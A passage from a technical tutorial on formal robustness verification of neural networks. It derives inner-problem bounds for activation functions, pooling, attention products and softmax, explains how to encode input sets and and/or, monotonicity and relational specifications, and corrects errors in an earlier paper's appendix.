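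Bound propagation methods, which carry linear bounds through the network, need the same calculation. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) fixes a slope $m$ and computes the smallest offset that puts the line above the activation function, $b(m) = \max_y\,[h(y) - my]$. For $\lambda < 0$, the inner maximum equals $|\lambda|\, b(m)$. For $\lambda > 0$, it equals $-\lambda$ times the offset of the highest line of slope $m$ that stays below the function. A formula derived for one method can therefore be used in the other.

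### ReLU and other piecewise linear functions

For a ReLU, $q$ has slope $\mu$ to the left of zero and $\mu - \lambda$ to the right. If $\ell < 0 < u$, then

$$q^* = \max\big(\mu \ell,\; 0,\; (\mu - \lambda) u\big).$$

Zero is a peak only if $q$ rises before it and falls after it, which means $0 < \mu < \lambda$. In the two-ReLU network $\lambda$ was $-1$, so zero was never a peak. If the interval lies on one side of zero, $q$ is linear on it, so only the two ends need to be checked.

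Any other piecewise linear activation works the same way, with one candidate per kink. For a function that jumps, such as the sign function, the candidates must include the limiting values from both sides of the jump, because the larger of them may not be the value at the jump.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid $\sigma(y) = 1/(1 + e^{-y})$ has derivative $\sigma(y)(1 - \sigma(y))$, which is positive and at most $\tfrac14$. Writing $s = \sigma(y)$, the stationary points satisfy $s(1-s) = m$, a quadratic equation with solutions

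$$s = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4m}}{2}, \qquad y = \operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad 0 < m \le \tfrac14.$$

The logit, the inverse of the sigmoid, converts each output value $s$ back into an input $y$. The two solutions for $s$ add up to 1, so the two values of $y$ are negatives of each other. The sigmoid curves upward for negative $y$ and downward for positive $y$, so the peak of $q$ is at the negative point when $\lambda > 0$ and at the positive point when $\lambda < 0$. The other point is a local minimum.

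For $\mu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and the interval $[-3, 3]$, the square root is $\sqrt{1 - 0.4} \approx 0.775$, and the smaller solution is $s \approx 0.113$, which corresponds to $y \approx -2.06$.

| $y$ | $0.1y$ | $\sigma(y)$ | $q(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.300 | 0.047 | −0.347 |
| −2.06 | −0.206 | 0.113 | −0.319 |
| 2.06 | 0.206 | 0.887 | −0.681 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.953 | −0.653 |

The maximum is about $-0.319$. A program that checked only the endpoints would report $-0.347$, which is too low by 0.028. With a thousand neurons in this state, the total would be too low by about 28, enough to "prove" a false specification.

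This error is easy to make when following the appendix of the 2018 paper. Dvijotham and colleagues derive the stationary points correctly in the text, but their displayed definitions of the candidates leave out the logit. Code that follows these definitions evaluates $q$ at 0.113 and 0.887 instead of at $\pm 2.06$. Since $q$ is below $-0.5$ at both points, the code uses the end value of $-0.347$. The definitions also move any candidate outside the interval to the nearest end, which is harmless and convenient for code that processes many neurons at once.

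For tanh the derivative is $1 - \tanh^2 y$, so the stationary points are

$$y = \pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1 - m}, \qquad 0 < m \le 1.$$

Again, the negative point is the local maximum for $\lambda > 0$ and the positive point is the local maximum for $\lambda < 0$. The 2018 appendix prints both candidates with a plus sign, so it omits the negative point needed when $\lambda > 0$. With $\mu = 0.2$, $\lambda = 1$ and the interval $[-3, 3]$, the true maximum is 0.606 at $y \approx -1.44$, but the printed candidates give 0.395. The identity $\tanh y = 2\sigma(2y) - 1$ provides a check on the derivation because it turns each tanh problem into a sigmoid problem with the same solution.

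Kern and colleagues derive the same points, although their main text has arctan where it should have artanh (their appendix is right). They also solve several other functions. Two of these are the ELU, which is $y$ for positive $y$ and $e^y - 1$ otherwise, and hard swish, which is 0 below $-3$, $y$ above 3 and $y(y+3)/6$ in between. Restated for the inner problem, the candidates to add to the two ends are:

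| Activation | Candidate, if inside $[\ell, u]$ | Can win only if |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $0$ | $0 < \mu < \lambda$ |
| Sigmoid | $\operatorname{logit}\big((1 - \sqrt{1-4m})/2\big)$ | $\lambda > 0$, $0 < m < \tfrac14$ |
| Sigmoid | $\operatorname{logit}\big((1 + \sqrt{1-4m})/2\big)$ | $\lambda < 0$, $0 < m < \tfrac14$ |
| Tanh | $-\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-m}$ | $\lambda > 0$, $0 < m < 1$ |
| Tanh | $+\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-m}$ | $\lambda < 0$, $0 < m < 1$ |
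| ELU | $\ln m$ | $\lambda > 0$, $0 < m < 1$ |
| Exponential | $\ln m$ | $\lambda > 0$, $m > 0$ |
| Hard swish | $3m - \tfrac32$ | $\lambda > 0$, $-\tfrac12 < m < \tfrac32$ |
| Hard swish | $-3$ and $3$ | $\lambda < 0$ |

### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer replaces each window of neurons with its largest value, $h(y) = \max(y_1, \dots, y_t)$. Each window has $t$ inputs and one output, so $\mu$ has $t$ entries and $\lambda$ is a single number. The inner problem is to maximise $\mu \cdot y - \lambda \max_j y_j$ over the box $\ell_j \le y_j \le u_j$.

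Suppose that input $i$ is the largest and has the value $v$. Every other input $y_j$ can then range from $\ell_j$ to the smaller of $u_j$ and $v$. It should be as high as possible if $\mu_j$ is positive and as low as possible otherwise, which leaves a problem in $v$ alone:

$$F_i(v) = (\mu_i - \lambda)\, v + \sum_{\substack{j \ne i \\ \mu_j > 0}} \mu_j \min(u_j, v) + \sum_{\substack{j \ne i \\ \mu_j \le 0}} \mu_j \ell_j, \qquad \max_j \ell_j \le v \le u_i.$$

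Each $\min(u_j, v)$ is concave and has a positive weight, so $F_i$ is concave and piecewise linear. Its maximum is at one end of the range or at one of the $u_j$, and a binary search on the slope finds it. The inner maximum is the largest result over all $i$. An input whose upper limit is below another input's lower limit cannot be the largest, so its range is empty and we skip it.

For example, let $y_1 \in [0, 2]$ and $y_2 \in [-1, 1]$, with $\mu = (0.5, 0.75)$ and $\lambda = 1$. If $y_1$ is the larger, $F_1(v) = -0.5v + 0.75\min(1, v)$, which peaks at $F_1(1) = 0.25$. If $y_2$ is the larger, $F_2(v) = 0.25v$ on $[0, 1]$, which peaks at $F_2(1) = 0.25$. The maximum is therefore 0.25, at the tie $y = (1, 1)$. No corner of the box gives more than $-0.25$, so checking only the corners would give an invalid bound.

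In the 2018 appendix, the first term is $-(\mu_i - \lambda)v$, which has the wrong sign. In this example the error gives 1.75, which is a loose but valid bound. When $\mu_i$ exceeds $\lambda$, it can give a number below the true maximum. The range of $v$ in the appendix also starts at $\ell_i$ instead of the largest lower limit. This includes values of $v$ that some other input must exceed, which can loosen the bound and destroy the concavity that the binary search relies on.

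The calculation handles each window separately, so it assumes that no two windows share a neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) also specifies disjoint windows. If windows overlap, we can repeat the relevant rows of $W^l$ so that each window has its own copy of the shared neurons, with its own multipliers.

### Simple layers, convolutions and skip connections

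In their paper on training a verifier network, Dvijotham and colleagues state what the method requires of a layer in general. A function $h$ from $n$ numbers to $m$ numbers is *simple* if one can efficiently solve

$$\max_{\ell \le x \le u} \; \mu \cdot x - \lambda \cdot h(x)$$

for fixed vectors $\mu$ and $\lambda$. They leave "efficiently" vague on purpose: a closed form qualifies, and so does a convex optimisation problem. The same solver also supplies activation bounds. With $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda$ equal to $-1$ in entry $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is the upper limit on output $i$, and changing the sign of $\lambda$ gives the lower limit.

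For any function that acts on each entry separately, the inner problem splits into scalar problems like those above. A linear layer $h(x) = Wx + b$ mixes its inputs, but its objective, $(\mu - W^\top \lambda) \cdot x - \lambda \cdot b$, is linear in $x$, so the problem has the same kind of solution as the one for a hidden vector $x^l$.

The treatment of linear layers also covers convolutions, the standard layers for images, which apply one small set of weights at every position. The matrix for a convolution is mostly zeros with the same few weights repeated, but a program never needs to build it, because the backward pass computes $W^\top \lambda$ without it. Average pooling is also linear. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, becomes a fixed scaling and shift after training.

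Skip connections add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Take a block that computes $V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) + x$. To fit it into the layer equations, carry $x$ along unchanged:

$$z = \begin{pmatrix} W \\ I \end{pmatrix} x + \begin{pmatrix} b \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{output} = \begin{pmatrix} V & I \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the upper and lower parts of $z$. The activation on $z_2$ is the identity, so its inner problem is to maximise $(\mu - \lambda)y$, and it is enough to check the endpoints of the interval for $y$. One can also drop the copy of $x$ and use $x$ directly in the equation for the block's output. This adds a term to the coefficient of $x$ in the Lagrangian, and the problem for $x$ is still linear.

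### A grid bound for any other function

An activation function without a convenient formula calls for the piecewise estimate described earlier. On each cell $[a, b]$, of width at most $w$, it bounds the two parts of $q$ separately:

$$\max_{a \le y \le b} q(y) \;\le\; \max(\mu a, \mu b) + \max_{a \le y \le b} \big(-\lambda h(y)\big).$$

The largest of these numbers over all cells is an upper bound on $q^*$, and its error is easy to work out. Let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant of $h$, meaning that $h$ changes by at most $K$ times the change in $y$. The bound on a cell adds $\mu y$ at one point $y'$ to $-\lambda h$ at another point $y''$. The true value at $y''$ is lower by at most $|\mu| w$, and the true value at $y'$ is lower by at most $|\lambda| K w$. So

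$$0 \;\le\; \text{grid bound} - q^* \;\le\; w \min\big(|\mu|,\, |\lambda| K\big).$$

In the sigmoid example, six cells of width 1 give a bound of $-0.219$, compared with the true $-0.319$. The error is just under 0.1, the formula's limit for $|\mu| = 0.1$ and $|\lambda|K = 0.25$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 this way takes 600 cells.

Evaluating $q$ at the grid points and taking the largest value is unsound, because that value cannot exceed the maximum of $q$ and usually falls short of it. A finer grid reduces the error but does not remove it. Sampling at $-3$, 0 and 3 gives the same invalid $-0.347$ as before, and sampling at every integer gives $-0.3192$, which is much closer to $-0.3190$ but still too low.

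Every $y$ is within $w/2$ of a grid point, so adding $(|\mu| + |\lambda|K)\,w/2$ to the largest sample gives a sound upper bound. On the integer grid this bound is $-0.144$, which is looser than the cell bound. A much smaller correction is enough if the second derivative of $h$ never exceeds $M$ in size, because on each cell $q$ then differs from the straight line between its values at the cell's ends by at most $|\lambda| M w^2 / 8$. For the sigmoid, $M \approx 0.096$, and the bound on the integer grid becomes $-0.307$. Halving the cell width divides this correction by four.

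### GELU, SiLU and functions that turn

The printed grid bound in the 2018 appendix evaluates $h$ only at the ends of each cell, which is correct if $h$ is monotone within each cell. GELU is not monotone, which is why its endpoint values failed as activation bounds earlier. Neither is SiLU (also called Swish), $y\,\sigma(y)$, which is used in LLaMA and other language models. SiLU has a minimum of about $-0.278$ near $y = -1.28$. For $\lambda > 0$, checking only the ends of a cell can then miss the largest value of $-\lambda h$ and make the bound too low. In the cell that contains the minimum, the program should use a number slightly below the minimum value, such as $-0.17$ for GELU or $-0.2785$ for SiLU.

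For GELU, bisection is a better method than a grid. The formula for GELU is $y\,\Phi(y)$, where $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $y$. The equation $h'(y) = m$ has no closed-form solution, but GELU is convex between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and concave outside that range, a fact that *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses in its own bounds. The derivative is monotone on each of these three pieces, so bisection finds any stationary point. A maximum of $q$ strictly inside the interval must lie in the middle piece if $\lambda > 0$, and in one of the outer two if $\lambda < 0$.

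Bisection stops with a small bracket $[a, b]$ around the stationary point, and evaluating $q$ at a point in the bracket would again give a number slightly too low. Where $q$ is concave, however, it lies below its tangent. If $q$ is still rising at $a$ and already falling at $b$, its maximum on that piece is at most

$$q(a) + q'(a)(b - a).$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and the interval $[-3, 3]$, the bracket $[-0.56, -0.55]$ gives an upper bound of 0.1052 on the inner maximum, and the value at $a$ gives a lower bound of 0.1051. Checking only the ends of $[-3, 3]$ would give $-0.296$, an error of 0.4 on a single neuron. The same procedure works for SiLU because it has the same three-piece shape, with boundaries near $\pm 2.40$.

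Kern and colleagues aim to avoid analysing the function's shape. The multipliers change at every step of the optimisation, but the activation function doesn't, so they do the slow work only once. They approximate $h$ by a chain of straight segments and shift each segment up or down until it lies entirely on one side of $h$. Solving the inner problem with this piecewise linear substitute takes two evaluations per segment, or one if the program first checks the sign of the slope. The substitute lies above $h$ for $\lambda < 0$ and below it for $\lambda > 0$, so the result is always an upper bound.

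The Piyavskii–Schubert method finds a safe shift using only a Lipschitz constant $K$. Since $h$ can't climb faster than $K$ from either side, its values at two neighbouring points give a tent-shaped upper bound between them. The algorithm evaluates $h$ at the point below the peak of the highest tent, splits that tent into two lower ones, and repeats. Whenever it stops, the peak of the highest remaining tent is a valid upper bound on $h$. Ordinary numerical routines choose where the segments begin and end. An inaccurate choice loosens the final bound but doesn't make it unsound, because the shift comes afterwards.

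They tested this within bound propagation rather than the Lagrangian dual. They compared their method with α-CROWN, the leading method that tunes its linear bounds by gradient descent, on 100 MNIST images of handwritten digits. On a GELU network, their method proved 75 images robust in 5,794 seconds, while α-CROWN proved 70 in 3,488 seconds. For LiSHT, the function $y \tanh y$, their method proved 86 and α-CROWN proved 9. Their method is slightly less precise than an exact formula where one exists. On a sigmoid network, it proved 31 images robust, compared with 33 for the closed form. A function with a closed form or a simple shape should therefore get its own solver, with the general method as a fallback.

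### Products of variables

Transformers contain operations that multiply one activation by another. The inner problem for a single product $ab$, which is to maximise $\mu_1 a + \mu_2 b - \lambda ab$ over a rectangle, is easy to solve. For fixed $b$ the objective is linear in $a$, so $a$ can move to one of its limits without lowering the objective. The same holds for $b$, so the maximum is attained at one of the rectangle's four corners.

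Attention uses many products that share factors. Each token, a word or image patch, has a query vector and a key vector, and the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the sum $\sum_h Q_{ih} K_{jh}$, up to a constant factor. With $n$ tokens, every query entry takes part in $n$ products and so does every key entry. The inner problem does split by the index $h$, but each part still contains $2n$ variables:

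$$\max_{q,\,k} \;\; \alpha \cdot q + \beta \cdot k - q^\top \Lambda k.$$

Here $q$ and $k$ hold column $h$ of the queries and keys, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their multipliers, and the matrix $\Lambda$ holds the multipliers of the scores. The maximum is again at a corner of the box. For each corner in $q$ we can compute the best $k$ directly, but $q$ has $2^n$ corners, which is 65,536 for 16 tokens and about $3 \times 10^{38}$ for 128. The problem is NP-hard in general, so attention scores are not simple in the sense above.

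Giving each product its own copies of its two factors makes the inner problems small again. New multipliers penalize any difference between the copies, and each product's inner problem can be solved by checking only its four corners. The bound is still valid, but it can be looser, and the number of copies grows with $n^2$.

Another option is to replace each product by linear bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from two planes that lie above $ab$ on the rectangle $[\underline a, \overline a] \times [\underline b, \overline b]$:

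$$U_1 = \overline b\, a + \underline a\, b - \underline a\, \overline b, \qquad U_2 = \underline b\, a + \overline a\, b - \overline a\, \underline b.$$

$U_1$ is valid because $(a - \underline a)(\overline b - b)$ cannot be negative, and $U_2$ follows in the same way. Earlier work always used $U_1$, although $U_2$ is lower on part of the rectangle. The smaller of the two is $U_1 - \max(U_1 - U_2, 0)$, which contains a ReLU, so existing techniques for ReLUs apply to it. Using this smaller bound improved precision on most of 1,400 verification tasks across ten transformer models, but running times were longer.

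### Softmax

Attention then applies softmax to each row of scores, which turns $K$ scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\operatorname{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}.$$

Every weight depends on every score, so the inner problem $\max_s\, \mu \cdot s - \lambda \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(s)$ couples all $K$ of them.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves the case $\mu = 0$ exactly. With $c = -\lambda$ and $y_j = e^{s_j}$, the objective is the ratio $(c \cdot y)/\sum_j y_j$. This ratio is monotonic in each $y_j$ when the others are fixed, so some optimum has every score at its lower or upper limit. Only $K + 1$ of these $2^K$ corners need to be checked after sorting the coefficients, because the best corner has upper limits for the scores with the largest coefficients and lower limits for the rest. In a classifier that tells the digits 0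 and 1 apart with 16 image patches, replacing a standard linear relaxation with this solver raised the share of correctly classified images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%, at a perturbation of 0.03.

The result does not extend to $\mu \ne 0$. The sigmoid is a softmax of two scores, $y$ and 0, so the earlier example with $\mu = 0.1$ is a counterexample. Its maximum is $-0.319$, at $y \approx -2.06$, inside the interval. Checking only the corners would give $-0.347$, which is too low to be a valid bound. Maximising $\mu \cdot s$ and $-\lambda \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(s)$ separately and adding the results gives a valid but looser bound, 0.253 in this example.

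Berrada and colleagues solve the problem with the linear term exactly, in time proportional to $3^K$ for a softmax with $K$ inputs. They need this only for a softmax over a classifier's labels. With ten labels there are 59,049 cases, which a cluster of processors can work through in milliseconds. With an attention row of 128 scores there would be about $10^{61}$ cases.

Longer rows fit the scheme if we break softmax into steps: exponentiate each score, add up the results, take the reciprocal $r$ of the sum, and multiply each exponential by $r$. The exponential has a closed form in the table above, and the sum is linear. For the reciprocal of a positive number $t$, the only stationary point is $t = \sqrt{-\lambda/\mu}$, which exists when $\mu$ and $\lambda$ have opposite signs. Each final product multiplies $r$ by a different exponential. For fixed exponentials the objective is linear in $r$,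 so we only need to try the two limits of $r$ and, for each, choose the best limit of every exponential separately.

Every layer in this version is simple, however many steps there are, but the relaxation also drops the equations between the steps, which can loosen the bound. Kern and colleagues make the same criticism of α-CROWN, which also breaks the Mish function, $y \tanh(\ln(1 + e^y))$, into elementary steps. On the MNIST network with Mish activations, α-CROWN proved 6 of 100 images robust in 16,172 seconds, while their method, which treats Mish as a single function, proved 66 in 6,213 seconds.

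## Encoding input sets and specifications

The input set appears in a single term of the dual function,

$$\max_{x^0 \in \mathcal{S}_{in}} v \cdot x^0, \qquad v = -(W^0)^\top \mu^0.$$

The set must be bounded, but it need not be convex as long as this maximum is easy to compute. The same calculation gives exact activation bounds for the first layer. Each entry of $z^0$ is a linear function of the input, so we can find its bounds by maximising the corresponding row of $W^0$, and then the negative of that row, over the set.

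### Norm balls

Suppose the input can be any $x = x^{nom} + \delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. The dual norm $\|v\|_*$ is the largest value of $v \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le 1$. Scaling by $\epsilon$ gives

$$\max_{\|x - x^{nom}\| \le \epsilon} v \cdot x = v \cdot x^{nom} + \epsilon \|v\|_*.$$

| Norm on the change | Dual norm of $v$ | Change that attains the maximum |
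|---|---|---|
| $\|\delta\|_\infty$ (largest entry) | $\sum_i \lvert v_i \rvert$ | every coordinate moves by $\epsilon$, in the direction of the sign of $v_i$ |
| $\|\delta\|_2$ (Euclidean length) | $\|v\|_2$ | $\epsilon v / \|v\|_2$ |
| $\|\delta\|_1$ (sum of sizes) | $\max_i \lvert v_i \rvert$ | only the coordinate with the largest $\lvert v_i \rvert$ moves |

The formula in the 2018 appendix, $b \cdot \mu - \|W^\top \mu\|_*$, leaves out $x^{nom}$ and $\epsilon$. It also has a minus sign in front of the norm, which turns the maximum into a minimum. In the two-ReLU network with both multipliers at $-\tfrac12$, $v = (1, 0)$ and the input term is 1, which gives the bound of 3 found earlier. The printed formula gives $-1$ for this term and a total of 1, although the output can reach 2. The sign of the bias term is also wrong and should be negative, as in the paper's main text.

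Pixel values are usually also limited to a range, such as $[0, 1]$. With the $\infty$-norm, the intersection of the ball and this range is a smaller box, so we can still compute the maximum exactly. With the other norms, we can compute the maximum over the ball and the maximum over the box separately and use the smaller one, which is a valid upper bound but may be loose.

### A few changed pixels

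An attacker may instead change at most $k$ coordinates, each by at most $\epsilon$. Changing coordinate $i$ adds at most $\epsilon |v_i|$ to the objective, and the gains from different coordinates add up. The attacker's best choice is therefore the $k$ coordinates with the largest $|v_i|$:

$$\max v \cdot x = v \cdot x^{nom} + \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{k} |v|_{[i]},$$

where $|v|_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th largest of the absolute values. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, extend this to coordinates with arbitrary limits $a_i \le x_i \le b_i$. The gain from coordinate $i$ is then the larger of $v_i(b_i - x^{nom}_i)$ and $v_i(a_i - x^{nom}_i)$, and the maximum again adds the $k$ largest gains. For a colour image, we add up the gains of a pixel's three channels before sorting.

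The corresponding formula in the 2018 appendix limits the number of nonzero entries in $x$ itself, not in the change $x - x^{nom}$. For an image, this describes pictures that are black except for at most $k$ pixels. Take three pixels with values $(0.8, 0.6, 0.5)$, each allowed to range from 0 to 1, with $v = (1, 1, -2)$ and $k = 1$. The unchanged image gives $v^\top x = 0.4$, and turning the third pixel black raises this to 1.4, which is the correct maximum. The appendix's formula gives 1, which is too low to be a valid upper bound.

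The set of few-pixel changes is not convex. With two coordinates, $k = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, it is a cross centred on $x^{nom}$, and its convex hull is a diamond. A linear function has the same maximum over both, so the input term is the same as if the whole diamond were allowed, including points where both coordinates change by 0.5. The dual bound can therefore be loose even though the input term is exact.

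Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how much this matters in bound propagation, which needs the same maximum. With a single changed pixel, their method proved robustness for 94 of the 97 truly robust images on one MNIST network. It proved none of 94 on a larger convolutional MNIST network, and none on their Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Few-pixel verifiers therefore divide the set into smaller cases. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses cases of the form "at most $k - l$ of the changed pixels lie outside a set $S$". The maximum still has a closed form, found by taking pixels in descending order of gain, skipping those outside $S$ once $k - l$ of them have been chosen, and stopping at $k$ pixels. Five changed pixels in a 28 × 28 image give about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of pixels to cover. Their verifier settled 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks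 and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method.

### Spanning trees and other discrete inputs

Inputs can also be discrete. Suppose each coordinate of $x$ corresponds to an edge of a graph and is 1 if the edge is selected and 0 otherwise. The selected edges must form a spanning tree, which connects all the vertices without a cycle. If the entries of $v$ are the edge weights, maximising $v \cdot x$ means finding the spanning tree with the largest total weight. Kruskal's algorithm does this by going through the edges from the largest weight to the smallest and adding each one that does not close a cycle. In a triangle with edge weights 2, $-1$ and $-3$, it selects the first two, for a maximum of 1. On a complete graph with ten vertices, it sorts 45 edges instead of comparing all $10^8$ spanning trees.

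Dvijotham and colleagues also list graph cuts among the suitable sets. A cut divides the vertices into two groups and selects the edges between them. Finding the cut of smallest weight is easy if no weight is negative, but here the weights are the entries of $v$, which can have any sign. The general problem therefore includes the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. Graph cuts satisfy the method's assumption only in special cases, such as planar graphs, or if we replace the exact maximum with an upper bound.

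### Rules with "and" and "or"

The dual function handles one inequality on the output, $c \cdot x^L + d \le 0$. If several must all hold, we check them one by one, with separate multipliers but the same activation bounds.

This does not work for a rule that requires at least one of two inequalities. Different inputs may satisfy different inequalities, and then neither holds for every input. If $p$ and $q$ are the two violations, an input breaks the rule only when both are positive, so the violation of the combined rule is

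$$\min(p, q) = p - \max(p - q, 0).$$

Let $p$ and $q$ be the amounts by which two linear inequalities are violated, with positive values meaning violation. The violation of "p or q" is then $\min(p, q) = p - \max(p - q, 0)$, and the violation of "p and q" is $\max(p, q) = q + \max(p - q, 0)$. The term $\max(p - q, 0)$ is a ReLU, so we can append it to the network as an extra layer. Nesting the two encodings expresses any "and/or" combination of linear inequalities. For example, the rule "the predicted label is dog or cat" requires the score of every other label $j$ to be at most the larger of the dog and cat scores. With ten labels, this takes eight checks, each with one extra ReLU. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* builds logical formulas from ReLU layers in its hardness proofs.

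A single "or" can be encoded without an extra layer. The minimum of $p$ and $q$ is at most a weighted average $\theta p + (1 - \theta) q$ with $0 \le \theta \le 1$, so the combined rule holds if this average is never positive. The average is linear in the outputs, and an optimiser can adjust $\theta$ along with the multipliers.

Suppose the two ReLUs in the two-ReLU network are separate outputs, and the rule is that at least one of them must be at most 1.6. Neither ReLU stays at or below 1.6 for every input, since each can reach 2. The best bound on their sum was 3, so their average is at most 1.5. The violation is therefore at most $1.5 - 1.6 = -0.1$, which proves the rule.

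### Monotonicity and pairs of inputs

Some specifications compare the outputs for two different inputs. For example, a network with a single output $f$ is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. Regulators require this of some credit-scoring and insurance models, so that a risk score does not fall when a risk factor rises.

Dvijotham and colleagues encode monotonicity with the input set $x \ge x^{nom}$ and the rule $f(x^{nom}) - f(x) \le 0$. The first term is a constant, so the rule is linear in the output. (The inputs also need upper limits, because the set must be bounded.) But this compares every input with one reference point only. Consider

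$$f(x) = \max(x, 0) - 2\max(x - 1, 0) + 2\max(x - 1.5, 0), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2.$$

The output rises from 0 to 1, falls to 0.5 at $x = 1.5$ and rises again to 1. It never drops below $f(0) = 0$, so the check succeeds for $x^{nom} = 0$, although $f$ is not monotone. The paper notes that the rule must hold for every $x^{nom}$, but each verification covers only one of infinitely many values.

In some applications a narrower check is enough. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, adds a linear layer before the network. This layer builds an image from a single number $s$, which scales the intensity. Each query checks monotonicity for one pair of background and target. The input set is an interval, so computing the input term only requires comparing the values at its two endpoints.

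To cover all pairs of inputs, we run two copies of the network side by side, one on $x$ and one on $x'$, with $a \le x \le x' \le b$. The copies have the same weights and together form an ordinary network of twice the width, with the violation $f(x) - f(x')$. The input term splits into one problem per coordinate. Each pair $(x_i, x'_i)$ lies in a triangle with corners $(a_i, a_i)$, $(a_i, b_i)$ and $(b_i, b_i)$, so evaluating the coordinate's term at the three corners gives its maximum. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that deciding monotonicity for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary verification.

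Linking only the inputs gives a weak bound. Even the network $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$ on $[-1, 1]$ defeats it. With multipliers $\mu$ and $\mu'$ for the two copies, the dual function is

$$\begin{aligned} g(\mu, \mu') = {} & \max_{-1 \le z \le 1} \big[\mu z + \max(z, 0)\big] + \max_{-1 \le z' \le 1} \big[\mu' z' - \max(z', 0)\big] \\ & + \max_{-1 \le x \le x' \le 1} \big[-\mu x - \mu' x'\big]. \end{aligned}$$

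The first term is at least $\tfrac12$, because its values at the two ends, $-\mu$ and $\mu + 1$, average $\tfrac12$. The other two terms are at least 0. So no multipliers can bring the bound below $\tfrac12$, although the true maximum is 0.

We also need a limit on the difference between corresponding neurons. Here $x \le x'$ implies $z \le z'$, so we can add $z \le z'$ to the activation bounds and maximise over $z$ and $z'$ together. With both multipliers at zero, the joint maximum of $\max(z, 0) - \max(z', 0)$ is 0, which proves the rule. In general, limits on $z$, $z'$ and $z - z'$ describe a polygon with at most six sides. The lines $z = 0$ and $z' = 0$ cut it into pieces on which the objective is linear, so we only need to evaluate the objective at the corners of these pieces.

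Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use such differences to verify global robustness, which requires that for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, a given output differs by at most $\delta$. Their linear program contains both copies of each neuron and the difference between them. When its bound is too loose, they split the problem on the sign of one of the differences, using the program's Lagrangian dual to estimate which split will help most.

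They tested this on 817 problems, from aircraft collision avoidance to traffic signs. RaVeN, an earlier verifier that bounds the differences without splitting, solved 115. Splitting on differences solved another 204, while two versions that split on individual neurons solved another 93 and 98. On CIFAR-10, the versions that split on individual neurons did better, solving 28 and 31 additional problems, compared with 23 for splitting on differences. Splitting on differences is still incomplete because knowing the sign of a difference does not determine the signs of the two ReLU inputs. It left about 500 of the 817 problems unsolved.

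The two networks can differ. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pairs a full network with a candidate circuit, a smaller part of the network meant to reproduce its behaviour. Both receive the same input, and the rule requires corresponding outputs to differ by at most a tolerance. Encoding this takes two linear inequalities per output.

The first version of VNN-LIB, the language in which many verifiers receive their problems, allowed only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge copies of a network into a single file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies, and that the file being verified is no longer the one in use. Their version lets a query declare several networks and mark two of them as equal.

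### Prediction switches and digit sums

Some specifications are easier to check by splitting the work between the verifier and a second program. Dvijotham and colleagues tried this on two tasks in 2018.

For the first, they trained classifiers on the commit histories of 10,000 GitHub repositories. Each day, a classifier predicts whether a repository will reach more than 40 commits within 250 days. The features include the time remaining and the progress towards 40 commits. An attacker can change the features by up to 3% at each time step. The question is how many times the prediction can switch between yes and no.

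For each day, the verifier first determines which predictions it cannot rule out. A dynamic program then finds the sequence with the most switches. For each prediction $c$ on day $t$, it computes

$$M_t(c) = \max_{c' \text{ possible on day } t-1} \big( M_{t-1}(c') + [c \ne c'] \big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 otherwise. If both predictions are possible on days 1, 2 and 5, but only "yes" on days 3 and 4, the answer is three switches. A loose verifier leaves more predictions in play, which can only raise the count, so the result is always an upper bound. On 100 repositories not used in training, the classifiers were easiest to attack early on, when they had little information.

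The second task uses two images of handwritten digits. The attacker perturbs both, with radii $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_b$ that add up to at most $\epsilon$, and tries to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. The paper omits the encoding, but the following one is valid. For each image and label, it uses the largest radius at which the verifier can rule out that label. A pair of labels is impossible if the radii found for them add up to at least $\epsilon$. For example, if the verifier rules out an 8 for the first image within radius 0.06 and a 0 for the second within 0.05, an attacker whose radii add up to at most 0.1 cannot achieve both. The largest error among the remaining pairs (at most 100) is an upper bound on the error the attacker can cause.

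Dvijotham and colleagues report that, for a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, their bounds were close to the errors an attack achieved. They plot the results for only one randomly chosen pair of images, which is weak evidence of how tight such bounds usually are.

### Nonlinear specifications

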